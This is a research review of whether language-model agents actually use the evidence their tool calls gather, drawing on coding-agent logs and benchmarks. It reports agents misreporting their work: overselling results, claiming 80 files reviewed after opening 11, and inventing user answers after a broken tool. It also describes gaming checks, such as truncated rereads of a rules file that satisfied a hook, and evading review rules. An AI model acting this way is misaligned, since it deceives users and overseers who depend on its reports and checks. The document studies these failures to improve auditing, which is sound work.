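# Do AI agents use the evidence they gather? Perfunctory information gathering by language-model agents and how to test for it

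## What it means to gather evidence and not use it

Perfunctory information gathering is a fault in which an AI agent makes calls to collect evidence, then chooses an action that does not depend on the results. An agent here is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) running in a loop, so that it can act as well as answer. Such agents can issue refunds, edit software and update records, and they are often instructed to check something first. It is easy to establish from a log whether an agent made the check, but much harder to establish whether the check affected what the agent did next.

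### The agent loop

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to use a tool, but, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool the model selects, adds the result to the text the model sees next, and determines when to stop. Some engineers reserve the word "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions. Others, including the makers of the coding agent Claude Code, use "harness" more broadly for everything except the model.

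*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The account has two charges, C1 and C2, and C2 is the suspected duplicate. The model first produces a tool call, a request to query the billing database for C2. The harness runs the query and returns the record, which is the observation. The model can then look up the refund policy, issue the refund, or decline. Unlike the query, the refund is a consequential action, since it changes something outside the agent. The trajectory is the complete record of the run, from the instructions through every call and observation to the final reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, the state of the world at the end, because an agent can report that it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

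*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies two terms from cognitive science to language-model agents. An epistemic action, such as the query, improves the basis for a later choice, while a pragmatic action, such as the refund, advances the task itself. With a Rubik's Cube, rotating the whole cube to see its hidden face is epistemic, and turning one layer is pragmatic.

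A tool call does not show why the agent made it. An agent that will base its decision on the answer can make the same database query as an agent that runs it because its instructions list it as a step. Liu and colleagues conclude that a log of tool calls is insufficient, and they want it to also record the pending decision, the evidence before and after the call, and the change the agent expected. These records would help an auditor, but the agent's statement of what it expected is also text generated by the same model, and it may be as perfunctory as the call.

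### Where evidence gets lost

Evidence can drop out at several points between the complaint and the refund, and the repair differs from one to the next.

The agent may never ask for the evidence it needs. It can refund the right charge in the right amount and get a success message without having established that the charge was a duplicate. The refund may even be correct. In a less obvious version, the agent looks up charge C1, reads an amount of $49.99, and refunds charge C2 because the amounts match. The log then contains a lookup, but not of the charge that was refunded. Liu and colleagues distinguish between an agent that doesn't notice its evidence is inadequate and one that notices but picks the wrong way to improve it. They propose to separate these cases by telling the agent exactly which step it needs in some runs and only making the step available in others, but they report no results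 from this test.

Information that an agent gathers may be missing when the model makes its decision. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness may truncate a long result or replace earlier turns with a summary. When one agent hands work to another, the handoff can omit where a fact came from or drop a detail that the second agent needs and can't recover by further reasoning. An agent can also save a query's output to a file and never open the file. In none of these cases has the model ignored anything it saw, so a better model would not necessarily help. The agent has still failed, because, as Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

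An agent may also disbelieve the evidence it gathers. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines an extreme case, in which a prisoner's captor is about to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A more ordinary example, in the billing case, would be an agent that believes the customer's account of events over the database record. Disbelief can be the right response, because a billing database may lag behind the bank or an attacker may have planted a false record. The agent is at fault when it discounts a result without grounds.

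Finally, an agent may accept a result but act as if it had not. When researchers say a model "believes" something, they usually mean that it gives the right answer when asked, or that they can decode the answer from its internal activity. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three moves in a simple grid world in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

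Some observations can go unused without making the decision worse. If the customer has attached a bank statement that already proves the duplicate charge, the database query is redundant. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, counts redundant calls as failures of selectivity, such as running text recognition when the trajectory already contains enough to answer. These calls waste time and money. Other observations are irrelevant, like the customer's postal address in a dispute about a double charge. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark in which agents question people before submitting a plan, includes control cases called twins for facts that don't change the plan, so that asking about everything is not mistaken for skill.

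Evidence that confirms what an agent was already inclined to do is a difficult case. Suppose an agent is inclined to issue a refund, finds the record marked "duplicate", and issues the refund. If it would have stopped had the record shown otherwise, it used the evidence fully, even though its action did not change.

### Use as dependence

What separates the ready agent from the perfunctory one is a fact about a situation that did not occur. An agent uses an observation when its action depends on it: had the observation been relevantly different, the agent would have acted differently, or would have been more or less likely to act as it did. In symbols, take an action *a*, the actual observation *o* and an alternative *o′*, and hold fixed everything the agent saw before. Then the agent used *o* rather than *o′* in choosing whether to do *a* if

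P(*a* | *o*) ≠ P(*a* | *o′*).

The word "relevantly" matters because not every change in the record should affect the refund. Changing "duplicate" to "separate purchase" should affect it, but changing the date format should not. An agent that refunded under one date format and declined under the other would be responding to an irrelevant detail.

Dependence in this sense is weaker than good judgement. Skyrms describes another character, the compulsive loser, who draws the correct conclusion from every experiment and then picks the act with the lowest expected value. If he handled billing, he would refuse refunds for duplicate charges and grant them for valid ones, so his actions would depend perfectly on the record. A test for dependence can therefore show that evidence influenced an agent's actions, but the direction of the influence must be checked separately to tell whether it was right.

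An agent hasn't necessarily neglected an observation just because its action doesn't depend on that observation alone. Suppose both the bank statement and the database show a duplicate. If an experimenter changes only the database record, the agent may still reasonably give the refund because of the statement. Philosophers who analyse causes counterfactually call this overdetermination. The experimenter therefore has to change or remove the other sources too before concluding that an agent that still gives the refund is careless.

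A single trajectory cannot show whether an agent used the evidence it gathered. Suppose a careful agent refunds only duplicates, while a routine one always runs the query and always refunds. If nine complaints in ten concern real duplicates, the two agents can make identical calls in those nine cases, and the routine agent may even write that the record confirms the duplicate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark, SafeActBench, whose trajectories show what information was available and what the agent did but do not establish what the model relied on.

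In the tenth complaint, the routine agent refunds the charge even though the record reads "separate purchase". This is an error, but it does not show that the record had no influence, because a language model's choices are partly random. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software draws from them, so the same agent at the same point may act differently from one run to the next. Anthropic runs several trials of each task for this reason. Consider an agent that refunds 95% of the time when the record reads "duplicate" and 20% of the time when it reads "separate purchase". The record strongly affects its choices, but the agent will still sometimes refund a valid charge. And an agent that declines one request in ten at random, whatever it has read, will sometimes decline just after reading "separate purchase" and appear careful.

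To tell such agents apart, the experimenter runs each agent many times from the same point with each record. If an agent refunds in 18 of 20 runs under "duplicate" and in 17 of 20 under "separate purchase", the record made almost no difference. If the counts are 18 and 2, the decision depended almost entirely on the record. *ToolGate* faces the same problem in engineering. It approximates the value of a tool call because a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the call.

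### What a lookup is worth

Decision theory has a measure for how much an agent stands to lose by ignoring what it finds. The value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it out for agents that must decide whether to put a question to a user, and their notation fits a database query equally well. Let *b* be the agent's beliefs about the state of the world θ, and let U(θ, *a*) be the worth of action *a* in that state. An agent that acts at once can expect at best

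V(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) · U(θ, *a*), summing over θ.

If it first asks a question *q*, each possible answer *y* would change its beliefs to *b*ᵧ, and it could then pick the best action for that answer. The value of the question is the difference:

VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y*) · V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*), summing over *y*.

The question is worth asking if this exceeds its cost.

Suppose the charge in the refund example has a 90% chance of being a duplicate. Refunding a duplicate is worth +10, refunding a valid charge is worth −100, and declining is worth 0. Without a lookup, refunding has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent does better to decline. With a lookup that is always right, the agent can refund duplicates and decline the rest, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The lookup is therefore worth 9, before subtracting the cost of running it.

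| What the agent does | If duplicate (90%) | If valid (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds without looking | +10 | −100 | −1 |
| Looks, refunds only duplicates | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Looks, refunds regardless | +10 | −100 | −1 |
| Looks, declines regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks, refunds only valid charges (the compulsive loser) | 0 | −100 | −10 |

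The agent that looks and refunds regardless gets −1, the same as if it hadn't looked. It does worse than an agent that never looks and refuses every request, even though nine of its ten trajectories contain a check followed by a correct refund. Liu and colleagues account for this in their version of the formula by defining the value of a decision relative to the agent that will make it. On that definition, the lookup is worth 9 only to an agent that will act on the result. It is worth nothing to the agent that always refunds, so anything spent on the call is wasted.

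The same arithmetic shows when an agent may skip the lookup or disregard its result. Suppose a mistaken refund loses 5 points rather than 100. Refunding blind is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, while a perfect lookup still gives 9, so the agent can sensibly skip any lookup that carries a penalty of more than half a point. Its confidence is still 90% and only the stakes have changed, which is why Dong and colleagues object to rules that have an agent ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. The reliability of the tool also matters. If a mistaken refund again loses 100 points and the database wrongly marks a fraction *f* of valid charges as duplicates, following the database is worth 9 − 10*f*. That is 8.5 when it mislabels one valid charge in twenty and zero when it mislabels nine in ten. Above that rate, the best policy is to decline the refund whatever the database returns.

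I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that information can never hurt a sound decision maker, a theorem that Frank Ramsey had already sketched in the 1920s, according to Skyrms. The theorem holds because someone who sees the result before choosing can choose separately for each result, and can always do what they would have done without it. The gain is zero only if every possible result would lead to the same act, as with an irrelevant lookup, or if the decision maker already knows the result, as with a redundant one. A lookup that happens to confirm the plan meets neither condition, so it was worth making.

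Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking is free and does not change the thing being examined. He gives the example of the film comedian Costello, who lights his only match to make sure it is dry. The second assumption can fail for software agents, since running a script to see whether it works may change the files it works on. The assumption that matters most for perfunctory gathering is that the decision maker is certain of updating correctly on the result and then choosing the best act. The prisoner with the worm fails the first of these two requirements, and the compulsive loser fails the second. Unless both are met, the theorem does not guarantee that looking first is worth anything.

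### Rules that a call alone can satisfy

Safeguards on agents often rely on that guarantee. "Check before acting" is a procedural requirement, which an agent meets just by making the call. A substantive requirement is that the result affect what the agent does, for instance that it refund C2 only if the record for C2 shows a duplicate. An agent that checks the record and refunds regardless follows the procedural rule in every run but breaks the substantive rule in one run out of ten, and that run costs 100.

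Anthropic's illustrative test for a customer-service agent contains both kinds of rule. One part requires the agent to call a tool named verify_identity but does not mention the tool's result, so an agent that issued the refund after a failed verification would still satisfy that part. Another part asks a grader whether the agent's response was grounded in what the refund-policy tool returned. This requirement is substantive, and it is harder to score because the grader has only the finished transcript.

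Even the procedural kind is worth auditing. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told agents to open files one at a time, then compared their stated plans with their tool-call logs. Under the default wording, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to it ten times out of ten and bypassed it every time. The paper is a single-author preprint with sweeping claims, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates should not be applied to current systems. Its argument for checking logs rather than replies does not depend on those rates. However, a log can only reveal skipped steps. An agent that opened all fifty files in turn but let none of them affect its summary would comply in full, so Shin plants errors in the files to verify that the work was genuine.

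A procedural rule can also do some harm, because it produces a record that looks like diligence. A supervisor who sees a lookup before every refund may relax, though the routine agent's lookups are not a good reason to. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Feldman and March observed that organisations also gather more information than they use and still ask for more. They attributed this to social norms that give the use of information a symbolic value. Their explanation concerns people and does not transfer to a language model as it stands, but the pattern in the records would look much the same.

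In the refund example, the harness can read the status field itself and block the payment unless the field is "duplicate", so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the record. But most evidence is not a single field. When an agent reads a module before editing it, or a patient's history before booking a procedure, no simple filter can compute how that material bears on the action. A designer can require that the right evidence, about the right object, be in view before the action, as SafeActBench does, and can also require that the evidence support the action. The routine agent meets both requirements nine times in ten. Only a requirement that the action depend on the evidence rules that agent out, and whether it does depend on the evidence has to be tested.

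Different kinds of study cover different parts of the problem. Recorded sessions show how often agents at ordinary work act without looking or against what they have just read. Benchmarks that track established facts show whether an agent had the right evidence before it acted. Researchers can plant useful information to see whether an agent uses what it comes across, and they can alter tool results and rerun the agent to test directly whether its behavior depends on them. Measurements of written reasoning and of a model's internals may help locate where the evidence was lost.

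## What recorded sessions of coding agents show

Software development leaves fuller records than most of the work that agents do. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and its harness can save every call and its result. Some of the logs researchers have studied come from developers using agents on their own projects, where the tasks are real but there is no answer key. Others come from benchmarks, where experimenters run hidden tests on the finished code. Both kinds of log include cases where agents ignored results they had received. The reported frequency of such cases depends a good deal on what the researchers chose to count.

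### Reports that go beyond the log

An agent's own report of its work is the easiest part of a session to check against the log. A developer who returns an hour after handing over a task may read nothing else. One group of researchers screened 8,600 real sessions, from the public collection SWE-chat and their own use of coding agents, for what they called overselling. A report oversells if it would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the log supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate account. This includes expressing certainty about something the agent never checked, leaving out errors in its tool output, and claiming work it didn't do. Leaving out an error is the closest of these to perfunctory gathering, because the agent had the evidence.

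In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty acknowledgment. After each call, the agent named a choice in its reasoning that the user had supposedly made. It then saved a list of a dozen decisions, none of which had any support in the tool's output. The user asked where the answers had come from. This case doesn't show that the agent would have ignored real answers. It may record answers faithfully when it receives them, and inventing them after a tool failure is a separate fault with its own remedies.

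Claude Opus 5 screened each transcript against a written rubric. When it flagged a severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument for the agent and then decided whether the verdict should stand. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling, and 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening or evading a check on its work. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user's sessions had explicit review rules to break. The researchers did not try to measure laziness, because they found it hard to prove from a transcript that an agent had neglected something. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents look without using what they find.

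Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it established. This is about twenty times the rate of severe overselling in the same collection, mainly because this study also counted minor errors, such as a wrong number of files. Both figures come from an unusual population of developers who agreed to publish their logs alongside open-source code, and sessions whose output the developer threw away may have left no log.

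To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They located each disputed claim in the transcript, recovered the full report around it, and compared the claim with the original request and the records of the work. They counted evidence from later in the session only if it concerned the same object in the same state, because a test that fails after further edits does not show that an earlier claim was false. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently. They could settle 339 of the 395 claims, and 235 of those (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. This percentage is a share of admitted errors, not of all reports, and the selection probably inflates it, because users tend to notice a broken feature as soon as they try it but may never notice a misread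 line in a log.

In 56 of the claims that overstated success, the agent relied on a genuine result but took it to prove something further. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, and it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally in the real program, but it hung there immediately. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it cited had examined an older version of the code. Its evidence was about the wrong object, as when an agent looks up charge C1 and refunds charge C2. A third agent filtered a code checker's output so that it saw only the line counting the files checked, and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

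None of these three agents ignored a result. A claim can depend entirely on a test and still go beyond what the test showed, so comparing reports with logs finds misused evidence as well as unused evidence. The comparison works fairly well even without human readers. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the logs and guidance based on their list of error types, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. It caught 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

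### An agent that kept rereading its rules

Skipped tool calls are easy to find in a session's log. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, describes a case she heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files one by one. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and provided a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. The published account is third-hand, but anyone with the log could check it by counting the files the agent opened.

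A tool call that is made but returns almost nothing is harder to notice than a missing one. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* is a developer's account of such a case. The developer kept coding rules in a file named CLAUDE2.md and had set up a hook, an automatic instruction that the harness inserts into the session, to make the agent reread the file from time to time. The agent's first tool call had to be a read of that file, even if the text was already in context, and the agent then had to output the sentence "I reread CLAUDE2.md".

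The agent did all of this and then broke one of the rules. When the developer examined the calls, they found that the agent had used an optional parameter that limits how many lines the read tool returns. In seven successive reads, it asked for 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, each time leaving out most of the file. The habit apparently began when the hook fired twice in quick succession. The agent read the whole file the first time, but only part of it the second time and in later reads.

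The announcement is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, because the developer had dictated it word for word. An agent told to output a fixed sentence after a call can do so whatever the call returns. The developer had also written that "the tool invocations are the requirement", which made the instruction a plainly procedural rule, and the agent satisfied it with as little work as possible. When the developer asked why, the agent replied that it had optimised for passing the check and not for the check's purpose. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the agent gave it after being accused, and it does not establish why the reads got shorter.

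It is also uncertain how much harm the short reads did. If the full text from the first read was still in the agent's context, the later reads would have added nothing, and the agent broke a rule it already had. The developer had set up the hook to learn whether repeated exposure to instructions improves compliance, and one session cannot answer that. The account doesn't identify the broken rule, but compares the lapse to a recipe containing peanuts for someone with a deadly allergy. One commenter objected that nobody had been in danger, and another thought the agent was right to skim an order that came with no reason. A third replied that a compiler stops and reports the problem when it cannot find a file, and that a coding agent should do the same.

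Auditors need logs that include the parameters of each call and the text it returned. If the log in this case had kept only tool names and file paths, the agent would have appeared to make seven faithful rereadings, and an auditor would have missed the line limit that showed otherwise.

### Fewer reads before each edit

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, posted a complaint on GitHub with an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, that looked for a decline in diligence over months of work. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times the agent read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's team also ran a script that detected when the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*,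 the script detected no instances in early March and then about ten a day.

In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted a text with the same totals as this analysis and explained that Claude had produced it from his data. He added that Claude had deleted his logs from January, when it still worked as he expected. Claude, the agent he was complaining about, therefore analysed its own decline, and only a summary remains of January, the best month for comparison.

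Even if the counts are right, they measure how much the agent gathered, not how much it used. Two reads before an edit may be plenty for a small change. A drop from 6.6 reads to 2 in a steady working environment is still a reason to worry, since an agent cannot use a file it has not opened.

Laurenzo linked the decline to a software change, labelled 12 February, that hid the agent's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning. Anthropic later acknowledged that users had been right about the drop in quality and traced it to three other changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April. On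 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn. The third change was an instruction meant to make the agent more concise. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April.

The dates only partly fit the complaint. The script's first catches came a few days after the change in reasoning effort and more than two weeks before the bug, so the bug cannot have started the problem. Neither the bug nor the lower effort setting can explain why benvanik noticed the agent getting worse in February.

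Anthropic writes that, with the bug, the agent went on working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course. Such an agent may still have a file in its context but have lost the conclusion it drew from that file. Willison (2026) stressed that the fault was in the harness, not the models. A rate of careless behaviour measured from logs therefore depends on the model, the harness and the default settings, any of which can change within a month.

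### Agents that stop with time left

Logs of ordinary work often do not show whether the result was right. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used hidden tests to check this. It gave nine models 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, such as building an interpreter for one version of the Lua language and then upgrading it version by version. Each step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one and has a time limit of two to four hours. An agent passes a step only if its code meets every hidden requirement. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed all the steps of a task in 18.5% of its attempts.

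Running out of time explains few of the failures. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent cited the time limit at the end of only 3% of failed steps, and 19% ended without a final report.

These figures come from 2,157 final reports, which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled without information about which model had written each one or whether the step had passed. Opus was also one of the models tested. A second round of labelling on part of the sample gave the same label in 94.5% of pairs, which shows that the labels are repeatable but not that they are correct.

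Not all of the 52% can be counted as neglect, because many of these agents may have seen nothing that contradicted them. On a task to build a layout engine for web pages, for instance, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In another group of tasks, agents have to speed up existing code to match a reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps in that group, the code gave correct output but was too slow, so an agent could sincerely report the step as complete.

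An agent's report that a step is complete carries some information. Of all steps, 65% failed the hidden tests, compared with 57% of those the agent had declared complete without reservation. The failure rate for the remaining steps, calculated from the same figures, was about 77%. But a developer who accepted every unreserved report would still be wrong more than half the time.

The agents in the 26%, by contrast, had found the defects. They used this evidence to tell the user, who is much better off reading that three checks still fail than reading "done", but they did not keep working. Stopping may have been sensible if they had no idea how to make the repair, and the unused time doesn't show otherwise. When the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave open whether a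 larger time budget would help.

Stopping early hurts later steps in this setting, because the next step builds on the unfinished code. Agents passed 70% of steps that followed a passed step and 14% of steps that followed a failed one. Part of that gap must come from weaker models and harder tasks, which produce repeated failures whether or not the agent fixes the defects it knows about.

Zeng and colleagues also describe sessions in which agents explained evidence away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was building successive releases of a library for processing three-dimensional scans and saw its program produce NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the code inherited from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. The agent followed the less authoritative of two conflicting sources, which is more an error in judging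 evidence than a failure to notice it. In another session, an automatic checker flagged 11 pieces of code and Claude Fable 5.1 judged them acceptable. Zeng and colleagues chose these sessions as illustrations and do not report how common such cases are.

### Whether a dismissed test matters

A failure in one of its own tests is some of the clearest evidence a coding agent can get. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents did after such failures. Ten agents each worked through 73 tasks. In each task, the agent developed one software feature in stages, building on its own earlier code. The agents could write and run any tests they liked. The experimenters ran hidden tests after every stage but did not tell the agents the results.

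Of the 2,630 stages, 367 ended with a failing test that the agent itself had run. In 321 of those (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. An agent can check this simply by running the same test on the code as it stood when the stage began, but the agents had done so in only 23 of the 321 cases. The same excuse appeared in the 8,600 real sessions that researchers screened, and there too the agents rarely checked whether it was true.

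The benchmark's other results make it less clear that agents dismiss evidence of their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task. The code passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 52.9% of the time when the final self-test had passed, and 47.9% when it had failed. Without the matching, the figures are 52.7% and 45.2%. With only 367 failed self-tests, sampling error alone is about five points in either direction, so the true difference could be very small.

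On this view, dismissing a failed test may be a reasonable policy. An agent whose estimate of success falls from 53% to 48% should change its decision about stopping only if its threshold lies between those two numbers. Acting on a bad test can also do damage. In one session that Zeng and colleagues describe, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and had the official standard for the protocol in its workspace. It reversed the order of a command's arguments, violating the standard, to satisfy a test it had written itself.

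Dismissed tests also cannot explain most of the failures. The percentages imply that about 920 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests had ended on a passing self-test, and only about 200 on a failing one. Even if every agent had responded to its last failing self-test with a perfect repair, at least five in six of those 1,304 stages would still have failed.

But the small difference between the two pass rates is an average over final results. When an agent takes a failure seriously, it fixes the code and runs the test again, so the stage ends on a pass. The failures that remain are those the agent chose to leave. If agents fix the failures that matter and leave the rest, the remaining failures will predict little, even though failing tests were very useful along the way.

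The leftover failures are probably of two kinds. Suppose four in five are unrelated to the agent's work, and code in those stages passes the hidden tests 53% of the time, as it does after a passing self-test. Suppose the remaining fifth point to real defects, and code in those stages passes only 15% of the time. The average is then 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 15, or about 45%, close to what the benchmark found. In that case, the agent would learn little from a failure alone, but it could learn a great deal by also running the test on the starting code, since a failure that appears only after the agent's edits is hard to dismiss as unrelated. The defence therefore depends on running the test on the starting code, which agents did not do in 298 of the 321 cases.

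Even that check can mislead in later stages, because by then the agent has written much of the starting code. If a test was already failing when the stage began, the agent's own earlier error may be the cause. Wang and colleagues trace 73% of failures after the first stage wholly or partly to defects left over from previous stages.

Unlike a passing test, a failing test also gives the agent somewhere to start looking, because it usually identifies an operation and the value that operation returned. The hidden tests in this comparison cover only the new behaviour of each stage, so a self-test that correctly showed the agent had broken an older function would get no credit.

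The strength of the defence also varies by agent. The table shows how often the code passed the hidden tests. It omits Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which each had fewer than 20 stages that ended on a failing self-test. The rates are not matched by task.

| Agent | After a passing self-test | After a failing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.0% | 51.0% |
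| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5% | 32.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 showed no visible difference in pass rate between runs whose final self-test passed and runs whose final self-test failed. Kimi K3 had a higher pass rate after a failing self-test, but it had so few failing results that this may be chance. Doubao 2.1 Pro's pass rate was over 12 points lower after a failing self-test. Hunyuan 4 Preview's was 11 points lower, yet it dismissed 44 of its 46 final failures and tested its explanation in 5 of them.

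An agent can reasonably set a failing test aside if it has confirmed that the failure predates its work and does not come from its own earlier code, or if it wrote the test itself and the specification contradicts it. It cannot reasonably do so merely because tests that agents write themselves are unreliable on average. That argument also does not apply to checks that someone else designed, such as a type checker or an official test suite, because these don't share the agent's misunderstandings. If an agent dismisses failures of its own tests as meaningless, it should not offer passes on those tests as proof that the work is finished.

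The self-tests predict so little largely because the agents based them on their own reading of the task. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 34, the agent had been given a specification that explicitly stated the missed behaviour. In 12, the behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the other 14, from the existing code. The agents misread or overlooked part of the relevant text and then wrote tests that repeated the error, rather than dismissing a warning. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs of the same steps differed from failed ones mostly in that the agent checked its work against something independent. On a task to build encryption software, Claude Opus 5.5 passed by running an official conformance suite and fixing the bugs it exposed.

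Coding agents in this benchmark failed much more often because they never found the evidence of an earlier mistake than because they found it and didn't act on it. After a failed stage, they didn't notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. In the 50 stages where they did notice it, they repaired it 34 times.

Most of these counts rest on labels that three language models chose by vote. One of them, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also tested in the benchmark and was made by the company that ran it. The first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. The author agreed with the models in 41 of 44 cases on whether an agent had backed up a dismissal with evidence, so the finding that such checks are rare is probably sound.

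### The run that is not in the log

Even in the 23 stages where the agent ran the failing test on the starting code, it may have done so only as a formality. The log can't rule this out, just as it couldn't distinguish the careful refund agent from the routine one. The agent seems to have ignored evidence in the 298 cases where it dismissed a failure without a check, but the log doesn't show whether it would have continued the same way if the test had passed, or stopped to investigate if the failure had been more alarming.

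Comparing different sessions does not solve this, because agents that end on a failing test have usually had a harder time than agents that end on a passing one. Any difference in what they do next may come from that difficulty rather than from the test result. To isolate the effect of the result, researchers would have to run the agent repeatedly from the same point with different results, which is seldom possible for real sessions. Yang and colleagues point out that their transcripts are not enough to restore the original working environments. A benchmark that runs in a controlled environment can save its state at every step, which makes such repeated runs possible.

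## Benchmarks that track what an agent established before it acted

Benchmark designers decide what is true in a task's simulated world, so they can list the facts an agent needs before it takes a given action. After the run, a program can replay the trajectory and check whether the agent observed each fact, about the right object, before it acted. This check identifies agents that reach the right result without the evidence for it, which comparing final states would miss. SafeActBench, the source of the refund example, works this way, and several other benchmarks use narrower or looser versions of the check.

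### When an action counts as supported

For the refund of charge C2, the list has three entries: C2 is a duplicate, C2 is currently eligible for a refund, and the amount is right. Lin and colleagues write R(*a*) for the requirements of an action *a* and define support as follows:

Supported(*a*) if and only if, for every *r* in R(*a*), the agent established *r* before *a*.

The program keeps an Evidence Ledger. For each fact the agent observes, the ledger stores the call that returned it and the object and state it describes. Looking up charge C1 therefore adds nothing to the ledger about C2, and a refund of C2 is unsupported even if the amounts match. The ledger also records the results of the agent's own actions. If the refund returns the identifier R42 and the agent must then notify the customer, the notice has to include R42, and the agent can't send it until the refund has gone through.

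The agent gets the instructions and the tools but never sees the list, and it may collect the facts in any order and by any valid route. To check that the program allowed for different routes, Lin and colleagues replaced some of the evidence in valid trajectories with equivalent evidence, such as the same fact from a different tool, and replayed them. The program wrongly rejected four of these because of an error in handling dates, which they fixed before the main evaluation. It rejected all 50 trajectories in which they had substituted evidence about the wrong object or an outdated state. Reviewers also judged 300 actions from model runs. The program had marked half of the actions as supported, and the reviewers disagreed with it on only five of the 300.

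The reviewers and the people who wrote the requirements were all members of the research team. Two annotators agreed on whether a requirement was necessary in 93% of 813 judgments, so the lists are not arbitrary. But a company with a more relaxed refund policy would write shorter lists and find fewer faults.

### Sound judgment, incomplete investigation

SafeActBench has 656 cases in six areas of work, including customer service, legal and financial operations, and healthcare. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. One harness was associated with the model's own family, such as Claude Code for Claude, and the other, Inspect, was shared by all the models. Each of the ten configurations attempted every case three times. The table shows how often the configurations met all the conditions of a case.

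| Type of case | What the agent must do | Cases | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Range over ten configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | Allow, block or defer a proposed action | 86 | 97.7% | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | Investigate, then decline to act | 175 | 63.4% | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | Gather the evidence, then take one correct action | 131 | 60.3% | 31.3–61.1% |
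| Linear workflow | Take two or more actions, each building on the last | 132 | 60.6% | 12.1–65.2% |
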